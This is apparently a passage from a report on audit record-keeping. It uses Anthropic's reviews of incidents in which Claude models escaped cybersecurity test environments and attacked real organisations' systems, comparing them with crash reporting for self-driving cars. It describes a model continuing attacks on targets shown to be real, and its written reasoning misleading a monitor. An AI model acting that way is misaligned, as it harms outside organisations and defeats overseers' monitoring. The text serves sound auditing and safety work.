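Reviews by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show what a late criterion can reveal about AI agents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar events.

The transcripts came from cybersecurity tests that measured Claude's skill by having it find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. They were then used to check whether a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. None of the transcripts were customer conversations, and the models ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

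Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents involving six of the runs. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This is strong evidence for keeping full transcripts, because a file of complaints would not have included those two cases.

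Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before then, the company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling works well for finding common problems but not rare ones. For example, a random 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs.

The July review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which reviewers could not have found by reading the original runs more carefully.

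Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from other evaluations and training runs. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people roughly 400 working years at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

With so many transcripts, the result depends more on how often the search misses an incident than on random sampling error. A search with only a 50 per cent chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, so finding all four is weak evidence that the search would find nearly everything. The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic already knew about these incidents, and all four came from tests built by the same outside company.

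Searchers could test this by hiding varied examples of known incidents in the archive. If they hid 59 independent examples and the search found them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of incidents like those. The test would not measure how well the search finds kinds of incident that nobody thought to include.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The earlier search had reported only that no other cases were as severe as the four, so the two accounts are consistent. An archive with no cases that meet a strict definition of harm can still contain many lesser problems.

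None of these numbers measures how often Claude would do such things for customers, who give it different tasks and use released models with additional safeguards. Even for the tests, six runs out of 141,006 isn't a useful rate, because the review included every run where internet access seemed possible. A better denominator would be the number of runs where the connection was actually open.

### What a transcript can't settle

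In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. The transcripts seemed to support this, since the models had often written that the systems were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew the claim, saying it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

Researchers restarted the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour most worried Anthropic, mostly continued as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments were possible because Anthropic still had the models. The original transcripts couldn't show what a model would have done with different evidence.

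A single transcript does not show how likely a model was to act as it did. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. But when researchers reran that part of the test, the model continued the attack in most cases.

The models' written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, they caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. Other safeguards, which can block actions while a model is running, reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

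Jang's language model made a similar mistake when it adopted the driving companies' descriptions of their crashes. In both cases, the grader relied on an account written by the party it was judging. An auditor can reduce this risk by grading each transcript twice, once with the agent's explanations and once with only its actions and their results, and having a person check any transcript where the two grades differ.

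Human checks can fail too. In Anthropic's review of its training environments, people sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. An auditor should therefore have a second person recheck some dismissed warnings.

### What a reusable record should contain

Lin and colleagues recommend deciding what claim an evaluation should support before designing the data collection. An auditor who receives the criteria late can't do this fully, but can still record facts that are useful for many criteria: the number of opportunities for failure, the operating conditions and how each event entered the record.

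In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asks for many of the same things, including monthly mileage by location, one up-to-date record per crash and identifiers that don't change between releases. It suggests judging the data's quality by whether a researcher can download it, run a program and get usable results. The driving and Anthropic cases suggest the following requirements.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
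|---|---|
| All runs or miles, including uneventful ones | Calculating a rate instead of only counting failures |
| Original measurements as well as events above a threshold | Applying a different threshold later |
| Place, date, software version, available tools and network access | Finding the relevant cases and comparing similar conditions |
| Whether a person or the system was in control | Attributing an event to the right cause |
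| A stable identifier for each event | Avoiding double counting and linking later updates |
| The definitions in force and the dates they changed | Distinguishing a real trend from a reporting change |
| Actions and their effects, separate from explanations | Checking the account that a company or model gives |

Someone also needs to keep a complete list of where the records are stored. In Anthropic's July review, the researchers could search only the transcripts they had located. Operators should also keep a working copy of each version of an AI agent, with its instructions and tools, so that auditors can run new tests when they can't settle a question from the old transcripts.

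Standard fields shouldn't replace full descriptions. IIHS wants NHTSA to keep the written accounts because they help answer narrower questions and find defects, even though they take too long to use for every study. It also wants clear limits on what companies can redact. Outside auditors may need confidential access to details that a company can't publish. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

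More detailed records cost more to produce, and privacy law may limit how long an operator can keep them. Companies may also resist having to file a long report for every minor crash. IIHS suggests a shorter form for these crashes, which would keep them in the record at a lower cost.
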